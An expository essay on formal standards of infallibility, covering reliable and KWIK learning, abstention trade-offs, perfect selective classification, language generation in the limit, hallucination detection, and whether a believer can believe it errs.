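The word is unnecessary once a requirement states what it covers. In his doctoral thesis, *Knowledge, methods and the impossibility of error* (2010), Dutant had already attached infallibility to methods, treating knowledge as belief based on an infallible method. The following schema does the same while leaving three things open:

**In every world in range R, for every proposition p in domain D, if method M yields belief in p, then p is true.**

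If R contains only the actual world, this requires only that S make no actual errors. If R contains the nearby worlds and D a single proposition, it is a strict form of safety, which rules out error in all nearby worlds rather than most. Extending D to all the possible answers to a question gives global safety. If R contains all possible worlds, D all propositions and M every way that S has of forming beliefs, it is infallibility. Sensitivity fits only if R can change with the proposition, since the nearest worlds where p is false depend on p.

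Narrowing any of the three makes the requirement easier to meet, so there are three ways to allow for Ben's mistake about the moonlight in world 4. In the table, D is either every proposition in the four-world model or only those about the rain.

| R | D | M | Does Ben satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four worlds | Everything | Looking | No, he is wrong in world 4 |
| Worlds 1 to 3 | Everything | Looking | Yes |
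| All four worlds | Whether it is raining | Looking | Yes |
| All four worlds | Everything | Looking while it rains | Yes |

Ben is the same in every row. Restricting R gives no assurance about dry nights with the lamp off, when he will still form false beliefs. Restricting D gives no assurance about his beliefs about the lamp in any weather, even in the rain, when they are always right. Restricting M leaves out everything he comes to believe on a dry night, including his correct beliefs about the weather.

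The restrictions also require different things of people who rely on Ben. If the exception is in D, they need only notice what he is talking about. If it is in M, they have to know whether it was raining when he looked, and they can ask him, since he is never wrong about the rain. If it is in R, they have to know that they are not in world 4, where the night is dry and the lamp is off. On a dry night they would therefore have to find out about the lamp for themselves, and would not need Ben's opinion of it.

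## What stops a system that never commits itself from passing?

A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never forms a belief, so it satisfies the three-parameter schema for any range of worlds and any domain. A requirement therefore needs a second condition that this program fails.

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, the computer scientists Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied how a machine could learn a rule from examples and never misapply it. They pointed out that a learner could meet the ban on errors without looking at any examples, by producing a program that always abstains. They excluded this solution by also limiting how often the program may abstain.

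### Reliable, and probably almost always useful

In their setting there is a population of cases and an unknown rule, the target concept, that makes each case positive or negative. One of their examples is the tax rule that determines who counts as a taxpayer's dependant. The learner receives a random sample of cases with correct labels. It then produces a program that can answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" about any case. Rivest and Sloan set two conditions:

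- Reliable: the program answers "Yes" only on positive cases and "No" only on negative ones.
- Probably almost always useful: with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of cases, weighted by how often they occur.

The learner must achieve this for any ε and δ above zero and any distribution of cases, in a feasible amount of time. ε allows for rare cases, and δ for an unlucky sample. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, at least 95 per cent of training runs must produce a program that abstains on no more than 1 per cent of cases.

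A reliable program must never get a case wrong, however rare the case or unlucky the training run. Rivest and Sloan give the example of a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter when all the generations between them have died. The program may decline to classify her, but it must not misclassify her. Leslie Valiant's earlier model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, lets the program misclassify a fraction ε of cases. Rivest and Sloan kept that limit but applied it to abstentions instead of errors.

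### Answering only when every candidate agrees

The learner starts with a list of all the rules that might be the target and crosses out any that conflict with a labelled example. The remaining rules are called the version space. Given a new case, the learner applies every remaining rule, answers if they all agree, and otherwise abstains. If the target was on the original list (an assumption called realizability), the learner never crosses it out, so a unanimous answer must be correct.

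Each remaining rule describes a way the world could be, given the examples. The program asserts only what holds in all those worlds, much as Ada, in the four-world model, believed only what was true in every world compatible with the sound of the rain.

The program is also useful, because bad rules rarely survive many random examples. Suppose there are K candidates, and each one that remains is wrong on at most ε/K of cases. The program abstains only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most ε of cases altogether. To remove all the worse candidates with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

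(K/ε)(ln K + ln 1/δ)

examples. For six candidates, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, that comes to 288. A PAC learner could pick any one remaining rule and would need only (1/ε)(ln K + ln 1/δ), or 48. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, but they give an idea of what the ban on errors costs.

For a rule as complicated as the definition of a dependant, the list of candidates would be far too long. Rivest and Sloan have a teacher split the rule into small steps, such as "is my child or my parent" and "is under 19 or in college", so that each step has a short list. While learning one step, the learner uses only examples on which all the candidates for each earlier step agree. If the finished program abstains, the learner can trace the abstention to a particular step and ask the teacher for more help with that step.

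Suppose a learner answers whenever all the rules on its list that fit the examples agree. No error-free learner with the same list and examples can abstain less. If two of the remaining rules disagree about a case, either could be the correct one, so any answer risks being false. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) gives this argument and applies it to a system that translates English questions about geography into database queries.

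The learner is trained on whole phrases paired with whole translations, with no labels showing which word corresponds to which part of the query. Given "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can still translate "area of Ohio" by taking the translation of "cities in Ohio", subtracting that of "cities in Iowa" and adding that of "area of Iowa". All the word-by-word mappings that fit the examples give the same result, even where they disagree about individual words.

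On GeoQuery, a standard set of such questions, the system made no errors and recovered 59 per cent of the full queries. GeoQuery violates some of the assumptions behind the proof, so the proof did not guarantee that the system would make no errors there.

### Knows what it knows

Rivest and Sloan's usefulness condition limits the share of abstentions only on cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples, so a system can satisfy it and still abstain repeatedly when someone keeps asking about rare cases. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK protocol, which limits the number of abstentions instead.

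1. The environment picks a target from a set H of hypotheses. The learner knows H but not the target.
2. The environment presents an input, which may be the most awkward one available.
3. The learner predicts the output or abstains. Any prediction must be within ε of the truth. A single worse one makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
4. If the learner abstained, it observes the correct output, possibly with some noise.
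5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the total number of abstentions must not exceed a bound B.

A program that always abstains fails as soon as the environment has asked more than B questions. (ε here measures the accuracy of a prediction, not a share of cases.)

When H is finite and there is no noise, a learner can again keep every consistent hypothesis and answer only when all of them agree. Li and colleagues call this the enumeration algorithm. Whenever it abstains, the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the correct output eliminates at least one. The target always survives, so the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

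In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron is an instigator and another is a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. With three patrons, A, B and C, there are six hypotheses about who has which role.

| Instigator | Peacemaker | {A, B} | {B, C} | {A} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | no fight | no fight | fight |
| A | C | fight | no fight | fight |
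| B | A | no fight | fight | no fight |
| B | C | fight | no fight | no fight |
| C | A | no fight | fight | no fight |
| C | B | no fight | no fight | no fight |

On the first evening, A and B come in together. The hypotheses disagree about whether there will be a fight, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, which leaves only the hypotheses in the second and fourth rows. C is the peacemaker in both. If B and C come in the next evening, the learner can correctly predict that there will be no fight, without knowing whether A or B is the instigator.

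There are eight possible groups, counting the empty bar. At the start the learner could predict the outcome for only two, the empty bar and all three patrons together. After one abstention it can predict six, and is unsure only about A alone and B alone. Seeing the outcome for either would resolve both, so it abstains at most twice on this run, compared with the general limit of five. For n patrons there are n(n − 1) hypotheses. With twenty patrons that is 380, whereas a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might have to see more than a million groups.

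Noise makes the limit on abstentions much higher. To predict the probability that a biased coin lands heads, the learner may have to abstain (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) times on the same coin, or 738 times if the estimate must be within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantees also assume that the target is in H. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) found in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that learning can be substantially slower without that assumption.

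Li and colleagues wanted abstentions partly because they show an agent where to explore. In their example, an agent crosses a network of paths whose costs it doesn't know. It tries the middle path, which costs 13, and fits a formula to its observations. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for the top path, so the agent keeps taking the middle path forever, although the top one actually costs 12. A KWIK learner would recognize that its observations do not constrain the cost of one edge on the top path at all, and would try that path.

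### What it costs never to guess

KWIK learning can be extremely slow for rules that are easy to learn by guessing. A conjunction is a rule such as "the answer is true if switches 3, 8 and 21 are all on". A learner that may make mistakes can answer "false" whenever it is unsure. It is wrong only when the answer is "true", and each mistake rules out at least one condition that the rule might have contained. With n switches, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues state that a learner that must never be wrong may need to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times, because it learns from a "false" answer only that at least one condition failed.

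For n = 40, that is 41 mistakes compared with about 2²⁰ (1,048,576) abstentions. At a thousand questions a day, the learner that never errs could still be abstaining after two and a half years.

The difference is even larger for a secret code of n binary digits, where each question asks whether a given code is the right one. A guesser answers "no" until it makes its one mistake, and then knows the code. A learner forbidden to err may have to abstain on 2ⁿ − 1 codes. If someone chose the code at random, each untried code is very probably wrong, as with the lottery tickets, but the learner cannot answer "no" because the code might be right.

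Reliable learning can also require infinitely many examples under Rivest and Sloan's conditions, even though they allow a fraction of abstentions. Kivinen (1995) proved this for rectangles in two or more dimensions in *Learning reliably and with one-sided error*. One illustration uses rectangles with one corner at the origin and cases scattered along the line x + y = 1. If the true rectangle is too small to reach the line, every example is negative. But for any point on the line that the learner has not yet seen, some rectangle contains that point and no other point on the line. The learner must therefore abstain on every new point, however many it has seen.

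Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) report in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* that results like Kivinen's led most researchers to abandon the model by the early 1990s, until El-Yaniv and Wiener revived it as "perfect selective classification". For rules that divide space with a flat boundary, they found that the number of examples a learner needs depends heavily on the kinds of query it can make. If the learner gets only labels for points spread evenly through a ball, the number grows like (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) in d dimensions. In nine dimensions, with ε at 0.01, this is ten billion, before factors that depend on the dimension. If the learner can also query which of two points lies further towards the positive side, the number grows only in proportion to d/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

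### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, asked how many abstentions a learner could avoid if it were allowed k mistakes. Their learner also keeps all the consistent hypotheses, but they no longer have to be unanimous for it to make a prediction. It predicts the majority's answer if few enough hypotheses disagree, and otherwise abstains.

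With one permitted mistake, the cut-off is the square root of |H|: the learner follows the majority if fewer hypotheses than this disagree, and otherwise abstains. With a million hypotheses, the cut-off is 1,000. Before the mistake, each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so there can be at most 1,000 abstentions. When the learner makes its mistake, the majority was wrong, so only the minority of fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survives. The learner then predicts only when the remaining hypotheses all agree, and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times. For k permitted mistakes, the limit on abstentions is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

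| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions, for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

In the last row the learner always follows the majority, and each mistake removes at least half of the hypotheses.

Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try each floor in turn. A second egg lets you take larger steps until the first one breaks, so a building of 100 floors needs about 14 drops.

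Allowing the first mistake reduces the number of abstentions by far the most. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) observes that banning mistakes completely makes sense only if a mistake is far worse than an abstention. The table gives an idea of how much worse. For some sets of hypotheses, a learner that never errs can need all 999,999 abstentions, so to justify the ban by the worst case, one mistake would have to be as bad as about 998,000 abstentions. This is plausible if the mistake launches a missile, but not if it recommends a bad film.

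The trade between mistakes and abstentions is less extreme for some rules. Suppose an alarm is connected to an unknown selection of 40 sensors and sounds if any connected sensor trips. If just one undecided sensor trips, and no sensor already known to be connected, the learner abstains and finds out whether that sensor is connected. If two or more undecided sensors trip, it guesses that the alarm will sound. When that guess is wrong, none of them is connected, so one mistake settles at least two sensors. The learner therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, while one that never abstained might make 40. Its mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 40, so it has the lower worst-case penalty whenever an abstention is penalized even slightly less than a mistake.

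Allowing k mistakes changes what a user can conclude from an answer, since any answer might be one of the k. But the learner can check whether its hypotheses were unanimous or only had a large majority. If it marks the unanimous answers, they keep their full guarantee. In the schema, this restricts M to unanimous answers.

### Banning one kind of error

Sometimes only one kind of mistake is serious. A spam filter that discards a genuine email does much more harm than one that lets an advertisement through. In *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour (2009) call a classifier positive-reliable if it never labels a negative case as positive. For the filter, this means never labelling a genuine email as spam.

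Such a filter doesn't need to abstain, because its negative label serves as an abstention. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 emails are spam, and the filter labels 150 of these as spam and everything else as genuine. Every email labeled "spam" is spam, but so are 50 of the 850 labeled "genuine", so "genuine" means only that the filter did not find enough evidence of spam. In the schema, D would contain only propositions of the form "this email is spam". The property is the same as soundness in a checker, which must never accept a false claim but may reject true ones.

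A filter that labels every email as genuine would also be positive-reliable. Kalai and colleagues exclude it by comparing the learner with the positive-reliable classifier in a fixed class that misses the least spam. The learner may miss at most a fraction ε more. If the best positive-reliable filter in the class catches only a third of the spam, the learner needs to catch only about a third. This avoids demanding coverage that no learner could reach, which a fixed limit on abstention would do for Kivinen's rectangles.

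*Reliable Agnostic Learning* does not assume that the true rule belongs to the class of rules considered. In return, the learner is only almost reliable and may produce false positives on up to a fraction ε of cases. To control both kinds of error, the learner trains one classifier that almost never wrongly answers "Yes" and another that almost never wrongly answers "No", and abstains where the two disagree. A tolerant version sets a separate permitted rate for each kind of error.

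These rates are shares of all cases, so they can mislead when one class is rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a test that misses every sick patient gives false negatives for only 1 per cent of all patients. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) instead limits errors within each class, so a 1 per cent limit would let the test miss one sick patient in a hundred. It also proves that a learner with n examples cannot in general avoid some surplus abstention, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples.

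### Why useful is still less than complete

A reasoner can always obey a ban on error by abstaining, but whether it can also be useful depends on the examples it has seen and the questions people ask. A requirement to be useful may therefore be impossible to meet, and whoever writes one has to decide which abstentions should count against the reasoner.

It seems fair not to count abstentions on trick questions, but this is hard to arrange. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream of T cases, most drawn from a fixed distribution and the rest inserted by an adversary. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only on an ordinary case, and the learner never finds out which cases those were. The paper proves that, even for some very simple sets of rules, a learner that doesn't know the distribution must expect a combined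 total of mistakes and counted abstentions on the order of √T. Earlier work had shown that a learner with full access to the distribution can keep this total on the order of log T. For a million cases, ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 compared with about 14.

Rivest and Sloan's condition allows a program to abstain on the same 1 per cent of cases for ever. In a health service with a million patients, that could be 10,000 people, and they might be the ones with rare diseases, whose doctors most need an answer. Coverage, the share of questions a system answers, is also easy to inflate. A system that abstains on 50 of 100 questions has 50 per cent coverage, but adding 900 easy questions that it can answer raises this to 95 per cent. Stating the required coverage separately for each important type of question would deal with both problems. Banning abstention altogether would go too far,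 since it would again require completeness, which means accepting every true claim in the domain.

The KWIK limit is harder to evade, since the environment can keep presenting rare diseases until the learner has used up its abstentions and must answer. But even a learner that never abstains again does not need to know everything. After the fight between A and B, the learner in the bar can predict every later evening correctly without finding out which of them started it, as long as neither comes in alone.

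## How much must a system know in order never to be wrong?

Before the first evening, the learner in the bar already knew that exactly one patron starts fights and exactly one other stops them. Guarantees against error usually rest on a few general truths like this one:

- Realizability: the true rule is on the list of hypotheses.
- Accurate observations: the outcomes that the learner sees are what really happened.
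- Stable cases: the rule behind the examples also governs the new cases, and these reach the learner unaltered.

In the schema, the assumptions restrict R to the worlds where they hold. Anyone who relies on the learner therefore has to know that the actual world is one of them, but doesn't have to know which rule is true.

### A bar with two instigators

Suppose that A and B both start fights, and that C stops any fight when he is there. The learner still assumes a single instigator. On the first evening A and B fight, which as before leaves only A or B as the instigator, with C as the peacemaker. The next evening A comes in without the other two, and there is another fight. This leaves only the hypothesis that A is the instigator, so the learner predicts that there will be no fight when B comes in alone. The prediction is wrong because B also starts fights, but the learner has no reason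 to abstain, since no remaining hypothesis disagrees.

The learner may keep being wrong. Under the KWIK protocol it sees an outcome only after abstaining, and it will never abstain about B again. If someone told it that B had caused a fight, it would have no hypotheses left, which would prove that the true rule was never on the list, but it would already have made the false prediction.

A longer list prevents this mistake. Suppose we add the three hypotheses in which two patrons are instigators and the third is the peacemaker. After the same two evenings, the learner cannot tell whether A is the only instigator or B is one too, so it abstains about B. The longer list also raises the general limit on abstentions from five to eight.

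Listing every possible rule would guarantee realizability. Each of the eight groups of patrons may or may not fight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. But however many outcomes the learner has seen, half of the remaining rules predict a fight for any new group and half predict none. The learner therefore has to abstain on every group it has not seen, and can only repeat what it has observed.

Inaccurate observations cause similar errors. Suppose A really is the only instigator and C is the peacemaker, but someone records the first evening, when A and B fought, as peaceful. That record rules out the true hypothesis. After a fight breaks out when A comes in alone, the learner concludes that B is the peacemaker, and confidently but wrongly predicts a fight when A comes in with C.

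A learner can do without realizability if its guarantee is weaker. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show that, under a condition on the learning problem, a learner that may abstain on some cases can match the performance of the best hypothesis in its class. This guarantee is useful but relative to the class. With two instigators, each of the best hypotheses on the original list gets one group wrong, so a learner could match them and still be wrong about B.

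### When perfect learning is possible

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, assume realizability and accurate labels, and ask how much coverage a learner can have if its answers must be certain to be true. They call this perfect learning. The best strategy is again to answer only when all the remaining hypotheses agree.

For a finite list F, with m random examples, the coverage of this strategy is at least

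1 − (1/m)(|F| ln 2 + ln 1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. (If there are fewer possible cases than hypotheses, the number of cases replaces |F|.) Coverage therefore approaches 100 per cent as examples accumulate. With six hypotheses, 72 examples are enough for 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, whereas the simpler argument used earlier asked for 288.

Long lists of hypotheses require many examples because the bound contains |F| itself, while the corresponding bound for ordinary learning contains only its logarithm. With a million hypotheses, a learner that may be wrong on 1 per cent of cases needs about 1,700 examples. For a perfect learner that abstains on at most 1 per cent, the formula gives about 69 million. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that this bound cannot be improved much in general. If each hypothesis makes just one case positive, as with the secret code, a negative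 example eliminates at most one hypothesis.

If the list is infinite, coverage can be zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, each hypothesis divides a plane with a straight line. All the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with positive points on the right-hand arc and negative ones on the left. Between any two positive examples, the arc bulges beyond the straight segment joining them, so a line can put a new point there on the negative side while still classifying every example correctly. The learner has to abstain on practically every new point, however many examples it has seen. An ordinary learner would draw any line that fits the examples and would soon be right almost everywhere.

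Coverage depends on how many of the examples rule out lines that the others allow. On the arcs, nearly every example does. If the points instead come from a few bell-shaped clouds (a mixture of Gaussians), most examples lie deep inside a cloud and rule out nothing new, so a small number determine which lines remain. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a coverage guarantee for this case that approaches 100 per cent as the number of examples grows, for any fixed number of dimensions.

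Given a new point, the learner adds it to its examples as a positive and checks whether a line can still separate the two classes. It then does the same with the point as a negative. If a line can separate them in both cases, the learner abstains. With these two checks, it never has to list the infinitely many lines.

### Altered cases and different populations

The argument that unanimous answers are true does not depend on how often different cases occur. If the new cases come from a different population but the same rule governs them, the answers remain true and only the coverage changes. Coverage could fall a long way if the hypotheses disagree on most of the new cases. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, give bounds on how much coverage remains after such a shift for several types of rule and distribution.

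In another setting, an adversary alters a case before the learner sees it. The learner gives a prediction together with a distance, called the reliability radius. The prediction is correct unless the true rule is missing from the list or the adversary has moved the case by at least that distance.

Suppose a lender knows that an income threshold separates borrowers who will repay from those who will not. The examples given to its learner include a borrower on 40,000 who repaid and one on 30,000 who defaulted, so the threshold lies between the two. If an applicant states an income of 46,000, the learner can answer "will repay" with a radius of 6,000. The answer is still correct if the applicant has exaggerated by less than that, because their real income is above 40,000.

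The radius depends on what the adversary is trying to do. Balcan and colleagues discuss applicants who alter their details only if they would otherwise be refused. If an application states an income of 25,000, the learner can answer "will not repay" however much applicants can alter their details, because an applicant who deserved the loan would have left the form alone, and it would have shown an income above the threshold.

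Balcan and colleagues contrast their guarantee with certified robustness, which ensures only that a small change to a case will not change the prediction. A program that approves every loan is robust in this sense, even if some of those approvals are wrong. Work from 2022 had defined robustly reliable learners for poisoning attacks, in which the adversary tampers with the training examples instead of the new cases.

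### Finding a list that contains the truth

Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on AI alignment, applies these models to a powerful but not especially reliable system that predicts how humans would answer yes-or-no questions. Its designers want to use its predictions when they can trust them and ask a human otherwise. The article argues that bounds on average error are not enough, because new questions may not resemble the training data and one mistake could be catastrophic.

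The article proposes KWIK learning with a hundred experts in place of the hypotheses. Each expert gives a probability that the human will say yes. When the experts who have done well so far disagree by more than ε, the system asks the human and scores the experts on the answer. This again assumes realizability, because at least one of the hundred experts must be good.

*Reliable prediction* warns that it is hard to show that KWIK learning works for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. A set of a hundred experts might well not include one that predicts human answers accurately on every subject. A much richer class would be more likely to include one, but the learner might then abstain on nearly everything, as it did with all 256 rules for the bar. How much a system must know in advance therefore depends on how short a list of candidate predictors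 its designers can justify. They might manage this for a bar with a few regulars, but nobody has a short list they could defend for human judgement in general.

### Producing true strings without knowing the language

A system that chooses what to say can get by with much less knowledge than the systems discussed so far, which answer questions chosen by someone else. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a system that must keep producing new correct items but may choose which ones. A language here is an infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English.

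1. An adversary chooses a target language K from a list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The list may be infinite. The system knows the list but not the choice.
2. At each step the adversary reveals a string from K. It may use any order, but every string in K must appear eventually.
3. The system outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells it whether the string belongs to K.

The system generates in the limit if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to K. In the older problem of identification, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the system names a language from the list at each step and must name K from some step onwards.

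Suppose the target language is either the set of all strings or the set of even-length strings. A system that outputs only even-length strings is never wrong, whichever it is. But the system cannot determine which language is the target from any number of even-length examples, because an odd-length string might still appear.

In that example, identification is possible in the limit, by guessing "even" until an odd string appears. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give another example where identification is impossible. The strings are the integers, and the languages are arithmetic progressions, including "all the integers from −3 upwards" and "all the integers". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the system guesses "all the integers from 0 upwards". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards from where it had stopped, until the system guesses "all the integers from −1 upwards". It then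 reveals −2, and so on. If the system never makes one of these guesses, the adversary continues upwards forever, and that guess would have been correct. If the system makes all of them, the adversary eventually reveals every integer, so K is the set of all integers and the system has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

Generating from the same list is easy. If the system has seen 7 and 10, then K is a progression whose step divides 3, so it contains 13, 16, 19 and so on. The system can output these numbers without knowing whether K has a smallest member. This is the rule of unanimity again, since every language on the list that contains 7 and 10 also contains 13.

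However, a system that waits for unanimity may never output anything. Suppose each language is a progression that runs upwards for ever, together with any finite set of extra integers. Then, for any number the system has not seen, some language contains everything revealed so far but not that number.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is nevertheless possible for every list, even an infinite one. Their proof uses critical languages. A language is critical at a given step if it contains every string revealed so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains those strings.

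1. K is on the list, say in place z, so only finitely many languages come before it.
2. If an earlier language lacks some string in K, the adversary eventually reveals that string and rules the language out. From some step onwards, all the earlier languages still in play contain the whole of K, so K is critical and remains so.
3. Of any two critical languages, the later one is a subset of the earlier one.
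4. At step t, the system looks at the first t languages, finds the last critical one and outputs a new string from it. Once K is critical and t is at least z, that language is either K or a subset of K, so the string belongs to K.

For example, let the list be the positive integers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and let K be the even numbers. The system outputs the smallest number it can.

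| Step | Revealed | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | positive integers | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | multiples of 3 | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | 36 | multiples of 3 | 3 (wrong) |
| 4 | 8 | multiples of 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | even numbers | 2 |

At step 4 the system is using the wrong language, but its output is correct because every multiple of 4 is even. On an infinite list it may go on using the wrong language indefinitely without making another mistake. (Checking whether one infinite language is a subset of another may be beyond a computer, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give a version that only has to check whether particular strings belong to particular languages.)

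Generation still depends on K being on the list and on the adversary revealing only strings that belong to K. The list must also be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct an uncountable collection for which an adversary can prevent any given system from producing even one correct string.

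### Not knowing when the mistakes have stopped

Generating in the limit is a weaker requirement than never being wrong. The system in the table made three mistakes, and in general neither the system nor its users can tell when it has made its last one. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) illustrates this problem using languages that contain every string except those in some unknown finite set. A system that never repeats itself will eventually stop making mistakes, because the set is finite. But the set might contain everything the system produces during any given period, however long. The paper proposes instead limiting the number of mistakes a system makes within a fixed time.

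For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that once the system has seen a certain number of different strings from K, it can produce an endless series of new ones without error. The list alone determines that number. This guarantee is much closer to infallibility, because users can ignore the system's outputs until it has seen that many strings and rely on them afterwards. No such number exists for identifying K, even when the only languages on the list are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings.

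Another relaxation lets the system make mistakes for ever, provided the fraction of wrong steps falls towards zero, as it does if the system is wrong only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues show that a system can meet this standard for some uncountable collections from which no system can generate with only finitely many mistakes. They also point out that a low error rate can be misleading. A system that keeps repeating a few correct strings and occasionally adds a new false one is wrong at very few steps, but most of the different strings it produces may be false.

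### Requiring the system to say everything

A system that only outputs "I am a language model" makes no false statements. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, use this example to explain why they also require breadth, the ability to produce every string in K that was not among the system's examples, which are drawn at random from K. As the number of examples grows, the probability that the system can produce anything false must go to zero, and the probability that it can produce every remaining string in K must go to one.

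They prove that, for most collections of languages, no system in a large class can meet both conditions. The class includes models that, like current language models, build text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The link with identification is fairly intuitive, since a system that can produce exactly the strings in K, apart from the examples, amounts to a description of K. Breadth has the same effect here as being opinionated had on an infallible believer, because a system that produces every true statement and no false ones has the complete truth about its domain.

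Requiring half of the truth is less demanding. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) measure breadth by listing the strings of K in a fixed order and taking the share of the first n that the system ever produces, as n grows. They had already proved that, for any countable list, one system can eventually stop making mistakes and still produce at least half of K in this sense. It cannot do better in general, because the adversary reveals one string for each string the system outputs, and the system gets no credit for strings already revealed.

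A system can cover half of the language overall and still leave large gaps, such as whole topics that it never mentions. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also require coverage within every sufficiently large region of the language. Even when the strings lie along a single line, the best coverage that a system can guarantee may be anything from zero to a half, depending on the list of possible targets. When the strings lie in a space of two or more dimensions, the best system for one target may have to do worse on another, so the designer must decide which targets matter most.

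### Detecting another system's errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that must judge whether a language model hallucinates. The paper represents the true statements by an unknown language K and the statements the model can produce by a set G. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector sees the strings of K one at a time and can check whether any particular string is in G. From some step onwards, its answers must always be correct.

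Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible for exactly those countable lists on which identification is possible. If a system can identify K, the detector only has to compare G with the language the system names, checking more strings at each step. Conversely, a working detector lets us identify K. We run it on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output, and choose the first candidate that contains all the examples and passes. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually rules out any that contains strings outside K.

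The arithmetic progressions show how detection can be harder than generation. Suppose that G is the set of all integers. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector outputs that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because K might begin at 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues as before. If this continues forever, K is the set of all integers, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector has output infinitely often that it did. A generator given the same list can avoid mistakes once it has seen two numbers.

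The theorem is about whether a model can produce any falsehood. Judging a single statement in the limit is trivial, because the detector can label it false until it appears among the examples, which requires no inference.

The result changes if the detector also receives falsehoods labelled as false. Karbasi and colleagues have the adversary present every possible string, correctly labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a string in G labelled "false", and reports none until then. This works for every countable list, which Karbasi and colleagues take as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback.

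The detector needs only one of the model's own falsehoods to appear with the correct label, so experts could label just the statements that the model produces. Labelling every possible statement would be far more than any group of experts could do. The detector doesn't need realizability, because it never consults the list of candidate languages, but it does rely on the labels being accurate. When it reports a hallucination, it has a labelled example as proof, but a report that there are none stays provisional for as long as the model can produce statements that nobody has labelled.

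## Can a system believe in its own infallibility?

Someone who relies on a reasoner may want to ask it how reliable it is, and one might expect a reasoner that never makes mistakes to be able to answer. Whether it can depends on which beliefs about its own beliefs are compatible with never being wrong. Three claims about a believer S are easy to confuse:

- S has no false beliefs: ∀p(Bp → p).
- S believes that it has no false beliefs: B∀p(Bp → p).
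- S believes that at least one of its beliefs is false: B∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p).

A person can have no false beliefs without believing that they have none. Ada, for example, has opinions only about the rain, all of them true, and no view about her own record. A crank may be sure that he is never wrong and still be wrong about most things. But anyone who believes that they have a false belief must have one, because if they had no other false belief, this one would be false.

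### Admitting to error

Let M be the proposition that at least one of S's beliefs is false.

1. Suppose that S believes M and has no false beliefs.
2. M is one of S's beliefs, so M is true.
3. At least one of S's beliefs is therefore false, which contradicts the supposition.

An infallible believer therefore cannot believe M. It cannot even believe that it could have been wrong, because that is false too. Someone who has merely avoided mistakes so far can correctly believe that they could have been wrong.

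The proof also shows that M is self-fulfilling, since anyone who believes it has at least one false belief. Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, gives a version of this argument that goes back at least to Arthur Prior. But Steinsvold also thinks that believing M is reasonable, because even the history of science includes many well-supported beliefs that turned out to be false, and most people can remember some of their own. He therefore proposes an "axiom of epistemic modesty", under which a rational agent rationally believes that at least one of her rational beliefs is false.

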